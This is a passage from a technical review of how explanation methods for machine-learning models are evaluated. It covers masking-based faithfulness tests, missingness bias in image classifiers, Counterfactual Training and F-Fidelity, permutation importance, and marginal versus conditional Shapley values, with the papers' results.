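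The objection also depends on a claim about what readers expect. Hase and colleagues have in mind the typical person who has heard that attributions identify "important" features. They acknowledge that different groups will interpret attributions differently, but they do not test what people expect. If expectations are the only problem, a tester could correct them by labelling each score "drop in confidence when a mask token replaces this word".

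Such a label would be enough for an engineer who needs a record of the network's behaviour, but it would do little for someone whose loan application a bank has refused. The application contained no mask token, so the network's response to one was not a reason for the refusal. The applicant wants to know how the network used the real entries, and for that purpose Hase and colleagues are right to distrust the score.

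Familiar inputs do not guarantee a good answer to the applicant's question either. Hase and colleagues discuss a network that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest set of digits that preserves the answer may return a single 8, even though the network counts all the digits. Critics blame the search method for such results, but Hase and colleagues reply that it found what the tester asked for. A tester who wants to find the digits the network uses must first define "uses" and then search for digits that fit the definition.

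### Black squares in photographs

Experiments on images give a reason, independent of readers' expectations, to avoid unfamiliar inputs. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) covered parts of 10,000 ImageNet photographs with 16-by-16-pixel black squares and recorded how ResNet-50 classified the images.

When the researchers covered a random half of each picture, the network assigned many of the pictures to a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It seemed to be classifying the pattern of squares instead of the visible parts of the photograph. Its answers also changed quickly when the researchers covered the least relevant squares first. After they had covered a quarter of the picture, most of its answers had little to do with the original ones.

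Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. They also found it with other filler colours, with irregular regions instead of squares, and in several convolutional networks besides ResNet-50. Blurring the regions reduced the bias, but it leaves some of their information in place.

They then ran a deletion test with four rankings of the squares. Three came from LIME, applied to the network under test, to a network of the same design with a different seed, and to a network of another design. The fourth was random. On ResNet-50, all four changed the network's predictions at roughly the same rate. Deleting the top squares of each ranking did change the output, consistent with the fixed-network argument, but a test that rates a random ranking as highly as the network's own explanation can't help us choose between explanations.

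LIME was affected too, because it computes its scores by blanking out regions. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight filler colours. The regions it ranked highest with different colours overlapped hardly more than randomly chosen regions would.

With a vision transformer, a tester can remove parts of a picture without filling the gaps. The network cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the tester can drop the tokens for the unwanted patches while the rest keep their position information. A convolutional network, by contrast, needs a value at every position because it slides small filters over a complete grid of pixels.

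With tokens dropped, a small vision transformer called ViT-S usually kept its original answer even when large parts of the picture were missing. When its answer did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. The deletion test could now distinguish the network's own explanations from those of a network with the same design but a different seed. Deleting tokens in the order given by the network's own LIME explanations changed its answers fastest, followed by the order from the other seed's explanations. The ResNet explanations and the random ranking had little effect.

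Dropping tokens tests the original network without retraining it. Jain and colleagues also trained new versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-S on images with half the patches missing. This greatly improved ResNet-50, and the deletion test could then pick out ResNet-50's own explanations, but ViT-S behaved much as before.

The ordinary ViT-S had not trained on images with missing tokens, so these inputs were still, strictly speaking, out-of-distribution. Its answers were sensible anyway, which suggests that an unfamiliar input does not always invalidate a test. Part of the improvement comes from the network's design, since ViT-S also handled black squares better than ResNet-50 did. But the remedy works only for transformers, so a hospital that already uses a convolutional network would have to replace that network to adopt it.

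### Counterfactual Training

For text, Hase and colleagues propose training the network on masked inputs before explaining it, so that those inputs resemble its training data. Their method, Counterfactual Training, doubles each training batch by adding a masked copy of every text in it. Each copy keeps the original's label and a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its words. A masked copy of the soup review might show only "The" and "waiter" and still be labelled negative.

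A masked input can keep its label even when the evidence for that label has been removed. The network is trained on many such fragments with different labels, so its best prediction is the probability of each label given the visible words. If those words contain no evidence, it should predict the overall frequency of each class. The network then learns to treat the mask token as a missing word that could have been anything that fits.

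Counterfactual Training lowered test accuracy only slightly, by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text datasets. The largest loss was about 1.5 points, on Evidence Inference, a set of reports of medical trials, and there was no loss on the fact-checking dataset FEVER. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes a similar method, masked fine-tuning, for the language model RoBERTa and reports no loss of performance on any of 16 datasets. The paper also uses a statistical test to check that masked text is no longer out of distribution for the fine-tuned network.

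The network tested is still the one explained, as long as the developer deploys the version trained on masked inputs. Counterfactual Training is therefore an option for developers who are still building a network. If a company already uses an ordinary classifier and trains a second one on masked text to evaluate explanations, it is again testing a different network from the one it uses.

The masked copies also differ somewhat from the inputs in a later test, because the copies lose words at random, while words in the test are removed according to an explanation's ranking. Training on real explanations would match the test more closely, but each explanation can take up to 1,000 runs of the network. Hase and colleagues used real explanations only in the last round of training, and the resulting networks sometimes scored much like ordinary ones, which suggests that they had not become robust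 to masking. The comprehensiveness test differs further because it keeps 50 to 95 per cent of the words, so most of its inputs fall between the masked copies and the complete texts.

### How far the scores moved

Hase and colleagues repeated their comparison of replacement rules on BERT networks trained on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and on masked copies of its inputs made under four of the rules. These networks were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary networks on inputs with missing words, and the differences between rules almost disappeared. The largest difference they report was 2.23 points, between blocking attention to the removed words and setting their vectors to zero, with 80 per cent of the words removed.

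Hase and colleagues recommend Counterfactual Training, using mask tokens, blocked attention or deletion to remove words. For an ordinary network, they recommend only mask tokens or blocked attention. The rise in accuracy with Counterfactual Training is unsurprising, since those networks were trained on exactly this task, and it does not directly show that the seed has less influence on the explanations. They say they cannot guarantee that this influence is completely removed.

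Explanation scores changed a great deal. The table gives average results on SNLI, in percentage points of confidence. "Masked" means networks trained with Counterfactual Training. Anchors searches for a set of words that almost always produces the same prediction when the other words vary. Random search tries random sets of words and keeps the best-scoring one. Parallel local search starts from ten random sets and improves each by swapping words.

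| Method | Sufficiency (lower is better), ordinary | Sufficiency, masked | Comprehensiveness (higher is better), ordinary | Comprehensiveness, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 | 34.01 | 43.22 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 | 55.72 | 48.86 |
| Random search | -1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| Parallel local search | -1.65 | 14.16 | 87.95 | 86.18 |

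Random search found fragments that made ordinary networks slightly more confident than the complete sentences did, but the best fragments it found for masked-trained networks left confidence about 15 points lower. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the comprehensiveness of random search fell from 55.78 in ordinary networks to 31.62 in masked-trained ones. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make the scores easier to optimise, because fragments that push an ordinary network's confidence towards 0 or 1 are easier to find.

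Training on masked inputs can also change how the methods rank. Anchors beats LIME on sufficiency in the ordinary networks but loses to it in the networks trained on masked inputs, so the choice of training could decide which method a developer adopts.

These comparisons show that training on masked inputs affects the scores, but they are open to the objection that Hase and colleagues raised against retraining, because the two columns describe different networks. Some of the change may occur because masked inputs are unfamiliar to the first network, and some because the second learned to rely on more words, since any of them might be missing. The experiment does not separate these causes. Hase and colleagues argue that better explanation scores are not a reason for developers to prefer ordinary networks, and that advice holds under either cause.

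### A separate evaluator

Another remedy leaves the original network unchanged and trains a second one to judge its explanations. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) presents such an evaluator, called EVAL-X, to detect explanations that encode the answer in the choice of features. This can happen when one network, the selector, picks a few features and another, the predictor, is trained alongside it to classify the input from those features alone. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives the example of a selector that picks a full stop from every positive text and a comma from every negative one. The predictor can then be right every time, even though the punctuation doesn't explain why a text is positive or negative.

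EVAL-X trains on inputs in which each feature has an even chance of being hidden. Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its true label, $r$ for the random mask and $m(x,r)$ for the masked input. The evaluator $q$ is trained to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q(y \mid m(x,r))\big]$$

Training on randomly masked inputs rewards the evaluator for giving a high probability to the true label. The mask is drawn independently of the input, so its shape contains no information about the class, unlike the masks in ROAR. A perfectly trained evaluator therefore outputs the true probability of each label given the visible features. The tester gives the evaluator only the features that an explanation selected and measures how often it predicts the right class.

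Jethani and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A network that used the whole image reached 97.8 per cent accuracy.

| Explanation system | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X selected a single pixel from each image. Its predictor could still classify the digit because the selector had already identified it and encoded it in the pixel's position. The evaluator, EVAL-X, had never learned this code, and its accuracy was little better than chance among ten digits. This is strong evidence that L2X's selections did not explain its answers. The success of REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues designed, is less informative because its predictor trains on random masks, as EVAL-X does.

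They also trained the four systems to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and asked two radiologists to rank the selections for 50 images. The radiologists almost always ranked REAL-X first. The other three systems scored between 51 and 54 per cent under EVAL-X, close to chance for two classes of about equal size. The radiologists ranked these three in the opposite order to EVAL-X, but differences that small mean little on 300 test images. In any case, the radiologists were judging whether the selected regions would support a diagnosis, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

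An explanation that omits an important feature can score almost as well under EVAL-X as one that includes it. In one artificial dataset, the sign of an eleventh feature determines which of the other ten matter. REAL-X selected this feature in every case and L2X in only 24.3 per cent of cases, but their accuracy under EVAL-X was almost the same, at 68.6 and 68.4 per cent. The gap was somewhat larger in how well the evaluator separated the two classes, at 0.774 against 0.742.

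Hase and colleagues object that the evaluator is a separate model, so its scores may not reflect how faithful an explanation is to the network being explained. Suppose again that a classifier calls "The waiter was never rude" negative because of "rude", and an explanation correctly selects that word. EVAL-X would probably guess "negative" from "rude" alone. The true label is positive, so the correct explanation would score worse because of the classifier's mistake.

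Jethani and colleagues allow the target to be a trained model instead of the true data. An evaluator trained on the classifier's outputs would estimate the classifier's average output when only certain features are known. That would bring the test closer to the classifier, although the tester would still rely on a second network's estimate.

### A fine-tuned copy

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) stays closer to the original network. It fine-tunes a copy of that network on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share $\beta$. The same copy can then be used to test every attribution method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each. Because the training masks are random, the copy cannot learn a link between their shape and the class.

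The test also removes less of the input than a normal deletion test. For example, an explanation might mark 4,000 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image as important, and the tester might plan to remove half of them. But with $\beta$ at 10 per cent, the copy was trained with at most 1,000 pixels removed, so the tester removes only 1,000, picked at random from the 4,000. The tester repeats the draw several times and averages the fall in accuracy. A second test removes pixels from the unmarked part in the same way.

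This procedure can also help determine how many features an explanation should contain. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 pixels matter equally, the rest hardly matter, and the explanation ranks them correctly. As the tester marks more pixels, up to 2,000, the test removes more of the important ones and accuracy falls further. If the tester marks 4,000, the test still removes only 1,000, and on average only half of those are important, so accuracy falls less. The score therefore peaks at 2,000, the true number of important pixels. Zheng and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming the copy handles missing pixels perfectly.

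To check their test, they took attribution maps that they considered good and added increasing amounts of random noise, making six versions of each. A sound test should rank the versions from least to most noisy. The table shows how closely each test's ranking matched this order when the test removed the most important pixels. The signs are set so that 1 is a perfect ranking and -1 is exactly backwards. Grad-CAM draws coarse maps from a late layer of the network. R-Fidelity, an earlier test, removes a random share of the marked pixels without any fine-tuning.

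| Maps and dataset | Plain deletion | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | -0.81 | -0.99 | -0.20 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | -0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity did best overall, but R-Fidelity matched it in three of four rows while testing the original network without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement over plain deletion in those rows must therefore come from removing fewer pixels. Fine-tuning accounted for F-Fidelity's advantage with Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100 and also helped on recordings from boiler sensors.

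The check is weaker than the perfect scores make it seem. It assumes that the original maps were good, since noise cannot make an already wrong map much worse. Noise also makes a map rougher, and Song and colleagues found that ROAR and ROAD favour smooth maps whether or not those maps describe the network better. A test with that bias could pass the check simply because the maps without added noise are smoother.

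F-Fidelity scores the original network's attributions using a fine-tuned copy, so strictly speaking it does not test the network being explained. The copy starts with the original's parameters, which makes it much more similar to the original than a network that ROAR trains from scratch, but fine-tuning on incomplete images may lead it to rely on features that the original ignored. A tester could compare the two networks on complete inputs, although agreement there would not prove that they use the same features.

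Zheng and colleagues found little need for their method on text. On film reviews and yes-or-no questions, plain deletion ranked the noisy explanations almost perfectly. They recommend first measuring the original network's accuracy with various shares of the input missing, and using the simpler deletion test if accuracy stays high.

This result and the large shifts that Hase and colleagues found in BERT can both hold, because the two experiments involved different comparisons. Ordering six versions of one explanation, from intact to pure noise, is easier than comparing LIME with Anchors. A distorted score can be good enough to order the six versions and still rank the wrong method higher when comparing LIME with Anchors.

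Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026) object to testing explanations against a single network. In *AGRI-Fidelity*, they study classifiers that detect disease in poultry from sound recordings, and observe that ROAR, ROAD and F-Fidelity all focus on the behaviour of one model. If a classifier has learned to rely on the hum of a ventilation fan, an explanation that highlights the hum will score well.

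Their alternative compares the explanations of four classifiers. They mark the moments and pitches that each explanation highlights, count how often the marks coincide, then shift each set of marks by a random amount of time and count again. They discount a steady hum because its marks coincide as often after the shift as before. Marks on a brief call from a sick bird no longer coincide after the shift, so they treat the call as a genuine signal if masking it also lowers a classifier's confidence.

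This helps to find out whether classifiers rely on sensible evidence, but it is a poor guide to what a particular classifier does. If the classifier in one barn relies on the fan, an explanation that identifies the fan is correct, and the farmer urgently needs to know about it.

### Filling the gap with likely content

The remaining remedy changes the input and leaves the network as it is. Instead of a mask token or a black square, the tester asks a generative model for something that would plausibly belong in the gap. Chang and colleagues took this approach with image classifiers in 2019. Hase and colleagues tested a version for text, in which a language model proposes words for the gaps and the tester averages the classifier's outputs over the completed sentences:

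$$\sum_{\tilde x} p(\tilde x \mid x_S)\, f(\tilde x)$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the words kept, $\tilde x$ for a completed sentence and $p$ for the probability that the language model gives it. There are too many possible completions to try them all, so they used ten samples. They had tried up to 100 and were surprised to find that ten worked best, by a small margin.

This replacement rule tests exactly the classifier being explained and, in principle, gives it only natural sentences. In practice, the rule had poor accuracy in the comparison of replacement rules and took more than ten times as long as the others, which made it too slow to combine with Counterfactual Training. The score also depends on a second model, whose errors the tester may mistake for properties of the classifier.

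Filling the gap with a language model, even a perfect one, would change the meaning of the score. Suppose the tester removes "cold" from "The soup was cold and the waiter rude". Because "rude" is still there, the language model may fill the gap with another complaint, such as "bland", "salty" or "late". The sentence then still contains two complaints, so the classifier's confidence stays near 0.95 and "cold" appears to have contributed almost nothing, whereas replacing "cold" with the mask token lowered the confidence by 0.25.

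Both figures are valid. Replacing "cold" with the mask token measures how the classifier's output changes when the review has one complaint fewer. Replacing it with realistic substitutes measures how much "cold" added to what the other words already implied, as a conditional average does for a table of records. The second figure could mislead a restaurant owner who wants to know which words the classifier relied on, because it is small for a word that the rest of the review made easy to guess, even if the classifier relied on that word.

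## Shuffled and recombined features in tabular data

The dispute over whether a replacement should fit the rest of the input is much older in work on tables of records, such as loan applications or hospital admissions, where each column is a feature. To remove an entry from a record, testers usually replace it with an entry from the same column of another record. The new entry is a real value, unlike a mask token or a black square, but the altered record may contain an impossible combination of values.

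### Permutation importance

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which are models that average many decision trees. A decision tree sorts records into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts the average outcome of each group. Permutation importance scores a column for the model as a whole, not for a single prediction. The tester measures the model's errors on a table, shuffles one column so that records swap values, and measures the errors again with the same model. The score for column $j$ is the increase in error:

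$$VI_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) \Big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the true outcome for record $i$, $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is the record after the shuffle, and $L$ measures the error, for example as a squared difference. The method is quick and works on any model. If the model ignores a column, shuffling that column doesn't change its predictions, so the score is zero.

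The table shows one possible shuffle for four invented people.

| Age | Years employed | Years employed after the shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 20 |
| 24 | 3 | 38 |
| 45 | 20 | 0 |
| 62 | 38 | 3 |

The shuffle has produced a nine-year-old with 20 years of work behind her and a 24-year-old with 38. The other two new records are unusual but possible. If the two columns had nothing to do with each other, a shuffle would produce only ordinary records, so the trouble comes from the dependence between them. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. (This is Giles Hooker, a different researcher from Sara Hooker, who led the work on ROAR.)

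Partial dependence plots, a common way to show a feature's effect, have the same fault. The tester sets a column to one value in every record, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. To plot the prediction for age nine, the tester sets every person's age to nine, which produces records of nine-year-olds who draw pensions.

### Ten features with known effects

To find out how much this matters, Hooker and Mentch simulated data from a known equation with ten features:

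$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \epsilon$$

All the features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is a small amount of noise, so the coefficients give the correct order of importance, with $x_1$ to $x_5$ tied just below $x_9$. The features were independent in one version of the data, and in the other $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation parameter of 0.9. In each simulation, the researchers fitted random forests, small neural networks and linear models to 2,000 records. They then averaged each feature's rank across the simulations.

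With independent features, all three kinds of model ranked the features in the correct order. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ were correlated, forests and networks ranked them above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and often above $x_9$, even though $x_9$ has a larger coefficient. The linear models still gave the correct order. The error therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model, which is a common combination in practice.

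More data reduced the distortion but did not always remove it. In a follow-up with coefficients of 0.8 for $x_1$ and $x_2$, a weak correlation distorted the ranking in small samples but not in large ones. With a strong correlation, the two features still ranked too high at 5,000 records, though less so than in smaller samples.

Hooker and Mentch explain the error by extrapolation, meaning prediction in regions where the model has seen little or no data. They use a simpler case, $y = x_1 + \epsilon$, in which $x_2$ has no effect but is strongly correlated with $x_1$. In a plot of $x_2$ against $x_1$, the real records lie along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Shuffling $x_2$ scatters them over the whole square.

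In the empty bottom right corner, $x_1$ is near 1, so the correct prediction is about 1. A tree has no training records there, so it predicts from whichever records fall in the same group. These may come from the top right, where outcomes are near 1, or from the bottom left, where they are near 0. The forest averages its trees and predicts a value in between. Its predictions in the corner therefore depend on $x_2$, and $x_2$ gets a positive score although it has no effect on the outcome.

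Networks go wrong in another way. When the researchers trained 100 networks on data of this kind, the predictions varied far more in the empty corners than along the diagonal. This resembles the influence of the random seed that Hase and colleagues object to in tests on text. The linear models extrapolated well because the true relationship was linear, including in the corners. A linear model of a curved relationship would have extrapolated badly too.

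### What a permutation score describes

A defender of permutation importance can reply that the scores are correct. The forest's output in the empty corner does depend on $x_2$, so any description of that forest should give $x_2$ a positive score. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) argues against the method but cites a theorem that supports this reply. By that theorem, a closely related index, also computed with unrestricted shuffles, is zero if and only if the model does not depend on the feature.

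Hooker and Mentch took their correct ranking from the equation that generated the data, not from the forest, so their simulation shows that permutation importance can misrepresent the process behind the data but not that it misrepresents the model. Still, the size of a score can depend heavily on how the model happens to extrapolate, and a hospital that wants to know which measurements matter for its patients learns little from predictions for impossible patients.

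They consider four alternatives.

- Replace each entry in the column with a random value that is realistic given the rest of the record.
- Drop the column and train a new model.
- Shuffle the column and train a new model on the shuffled table.
- Replace the entries with realistic values and train a new model on the result.

In the ten-feature simulation, all four gave roughly the same order for every kind of model, but it was not the order of the coefficients. They ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ lower when the two were correlated, because each could largely stand in for the other. For linear models, the scores are approximately proportional to

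$$\beta_j^2 \, \mathrm{Var}(x_j \mid \text{the other features})$$

where $\beta_j$ is the coefficient. With the correlation in the simulation, this gives $x_1$ only about a fifth of the score of $x_3$, which has the same coefficient. It even puts $x_1$ slightly below $x_7$, whose coefficient is half as large.

These scores measure what a feature adds to the others, much as ROAR does for pixels, and they have the same weakness with duplicates. An analyst who discards low-scoring columns might drop both $x_1$ and $x_2$ and lose a lot of information. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend also removing or shuffling such pairs together and then retraining.

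The choice of score also matters on real data. They trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature was among the important features by the standard permutation score, but it appeared quite unimportant when they shuffled its column and retrained the forest, presumably because other columns held much of the same information. An analyst using the standard score to choose columns might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which would be a poor choice. However, the retraining result does not prove that the original forest made little use of temperature.

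### Restricted shuffles

Replacing an entry with a realistic value avoids retraining, but the tester needs to know which values are realistic. In a 2021 revision of their paper, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou used knockoffs, which are artificial columns that imitate the statistical relationships among the real ones. Borgonovo and colleagues point out that knockoffs reproduce those relationships only under conditions that most real data do not meet.

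They start from an earlier method by Fisher and colleagues, which predicts a column from the others and shuffles only the prediction errors. Suppose a 24-year-old has worked for three years and the other columns predict four, so her error is −1. If the shuffle gives her someone else's error of +2, her new value is six years, which is believable. But a 17-year-old with a predicted value of zero might receive an error of −5 and end up with −5 years of experience.

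To prevent this, Borgonovo and colleagues use the rank of each value to convert each column to a normal distribution. They shuffle the errors on that scale, then convert the results back to the column's original scale. A very low result becomes one of the lowest values in the column, so nobody can have a negative number of years. They prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that the converted columns are jointly normal. They also apply the same conversion to knockoffs.

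Their remaining method moves each value only a short distance. It divides a column's range into narrow intervals, moves each value from one end of its interval to the other, and combines the squared changes in the prediction. If the intervals for age are two years wide, the 24-year-old may become 23 or 25, but not 9.

These methods give more realistic inputs, and Borgonovo and colleagues report that they identify the important features much better than unrestricted shuffles. However, the proof depends on the Gaussian copula, which does not fit data with a strict rule, such as that nobody has worked for longer than they have lived. Either of the first two methods also changes the test to measure the information in a column that the other columns lack. A restricted shuffle therefore gives a score of zero to a column with an exact duplicate, even if the model depends on that column alone.

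### Shapley values and two averages

When a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant needs an explanation of that one prediction. The best-known method for explaining single predictions on tabular data uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. The method treats the features as the members and the model's output as the earnings. SHAP, a software package that Lundberg and Lee presented in 2017, did much to popularize it.

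Imagine revealing the entries of a record one at a time. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Revealing feature $i$ changes the output by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, which depends on what is already known. The Shapley value averages this change over every order in which the $n$ features could appear:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

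Here $N$ is the set of all features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The values for a record add up to its output minus the average output. Shapley's method is the only one that meets a short list of conditions, such as giving nothing to a member who never changes the group's earnings.

To define $v(S)$ for a partly known record, testers usually take either the marginal average or the conditional average. Suppose we know that an applicant is 24 but not how long she has worked. The marginal average includes employment histories from the whole table, even one of 38 years, while the conditional average includes only those of other 24-year-olds. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average, but they treated the features as independent so that they could compute the marginal one, which is easier. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two averages agree only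 for independent features.

### A column the model never uses

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example of the difference. The model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first. In the data, the inputs are always equal, and both are 1 in half the records. For example, $x_1$ could record whether someone owns a home and $x_2$ whether they pay property tax. For a homeowner, with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the averages are as follows.

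| Features known | Conditional average | Marginal average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the conditional average, learning $x_2$ before $x_1$ raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, because everyone who pays the tax owns a home. Learning it after $x_1$ adds nothing. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is therefore $\frac12 \cdot \frac12 + \frac12 \cdot 0 = \frac14$, although the model never uses $x_2$. Under the marginal average, learning $x_2$ makes no difference in either order, so its value is 0.

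Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal average is the right one. They distinguish the facts about a person from the numbers entered into the model. Owning a home and paying property tax go together in the world, but the model's output depends only on the numbers entered. To find the effect of one entry, we should therefore change it and leave the others alone. Researchers in causal inference call this an intervention and write it $do(X_S = x_S)$. Observing that an entry has a certain value is different, because we also learn about related entries. The marginal average equals the expected output after an intervention, so by their argument SHAP's shortcut computes the right quantity.

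They wrote the paper partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average, as Aas and colleagues had done earlier in 2019. Aas and colleagues' method gives more weight to records that are closer to the explained record on the known features. For a 24-year-old, records of people in their mid-twenties get a lot of weight and those of pensioners almost none. Aas and colleagues also had a reasonable case, because SHAP's own definition used the conditional average, and the marginal average approximates it badly when features are correlated.

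Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, on simulated data and on smartphone recordings of people's movements. They defined a feature's correct attribution as its coefficient multiplied by its difference from the average, $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, and the marginal Shapley values came closer to this than the conditional ones did. The result adds little to their argument, because the marginal Shapley value for a linear model equals that formula by simple algebra, and anyone who prefers the conditional average would reject the formula as the standard.

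Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, extends the causal argument. He takes a linear model with coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and two features that have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The conditional Shapley value of the first is

$$\phi_1 = \Big(\beta_1 + \frac{\rho\,\beta_2}{2}\Big)\,x_1 \;-\; \frac{\rho\,\beta_1}{2}\,x_2$$

If the model ignores this feature, so that $\beta_1 = 0$, its conditional value is still $\rho \beta_2 x_1 / 2$. Rozenfeld shows that we would get the same conditional values by assuming first that $x_1$ causes $x_2$, then that $x_2$ causes $x_1$, and averaging the results. He concludes that using the conditional average confuses correlation with causation. The marginal average can include impossible records, such as a driving licence for someone under 16, but he regards this as a practical problem that testers can often reduce.

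His objection is serious if a Shapley value is meant to describe what would happen if someone changed an entry. It is much weaker if the value measures how much an entry helps us predict the output, because property tax does tell us about home ownership.

### Models that agree on every real record

The same example can also count against the marginal average. Suppose a bank trains its model twice and gets $f = x_1$ and then $f = x_2$. The two inputs are equal in every real record, so both models make the same predictions on real data, and testing on that data can't show which one the bank is using. Many other formulas also make these predictions, and the table gives the Shapley values of four of them for the homeowner.

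| Model | Marginal values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Conditional values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1/2 and 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| $x_2$ | 0 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| $11x_1 - 10x_2$ | 11/2 and −5 | 1/4 and 1/4 |

The marginal average differs between these models only because it runs them on homeowners who pay no property tax and on people who pay property tax but own no home, and neither group exists. In the last row, it gives two huge opposing effects that cancel out for every real applicant. Engineers often train models in ways that discourage such large coefficients, but the data don't rule them out.

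An engineer could still find the differences between these models by reading the formula, and an applicant might discover them through a typing error. If a clerk enters 0 for a homeowner's property tax, the first model still returns 1 but the last returns 11. The marginal values give some warning of this, unlike the conditional values.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2021) make the general case for the conditional average in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. If real records always satisfy some equation, such as $x_1 - x_2 = 0$, anyone can use it to alter a model without changing its output for any real person. The alteration can change the marginal values but not the conditional ones, so a dishonest developer could use it to mislead an audit that relies on marginal values.

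Their best evidence is an experiment on outliers. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features each. In 99 per cent of the records, all 20 values were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the other 1 per cent, the outliers, the first five features had the opposite value to the other 15. An isolation forest detector classified every record correctly. A correct explanation of an outlier should therefore give the five highest scores to the first five features. Marginal values failed this test for about a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often.

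The marginal average failed because it mixes values from different records. Combining half of an all-zeros record with half of an all-ones record makes a new outlier, so the procedure keeps creating the unusual combinations that the detector is designed to flag. This makes outlier detection an especially hard case for the marginal average.

Another of their examples is less favourable to the conditional average than they suggest. Its two features can represent disease severity and treatment intensity, and the model predicts these probabilities of death.

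| | Light treatment | Intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild disease | 0.2 (45% of patients) | 0.1 (5%) |
| Severe disease | 0.9 (5%) | 0.8 (45%) |

Frye and colleagues average Shapley values over all patients to find how much each feature contributes to the model's accuracy. Treatment's contribution is about −0.02 with the marginal average and 0.05 with the conditional one. They consider the negative figure misleading because it implies that including treatment makes the model less accurate.

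Now take one patient with severe disease and intensive treatment. The model gives a risk of 0.8, which is 0.3 above the average.

| | Severity | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal value | +0.35 | −0.05 |
| Conditional value | +0.19 | +0.11 |

The marginal values reflect the model's prediction of lower risk with intensive treatment at either level of severity. The conditional average gives treatment a positive value because intensive treatment is a sign of severe disease. A doctor who took +0.11 as the effect of treatment would wrongly conclude that treatment raises risk. All four combinations of severity and treatment occur in the data, so the marginal average doesn't use any impossible patients here. It only gives the rare combinations more weight than they have in the data.

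Frye and colleagues also connect the conditional average to retraining. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from which of ten other drugs they had taken. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional values of the original forest. Conditional values therefore give much the same information as retraining, without the need to train new models. They also share its main limitation, which is that they describe what the data contain more than what a particular model does with it.

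### Duplicates, products and the cost of realism

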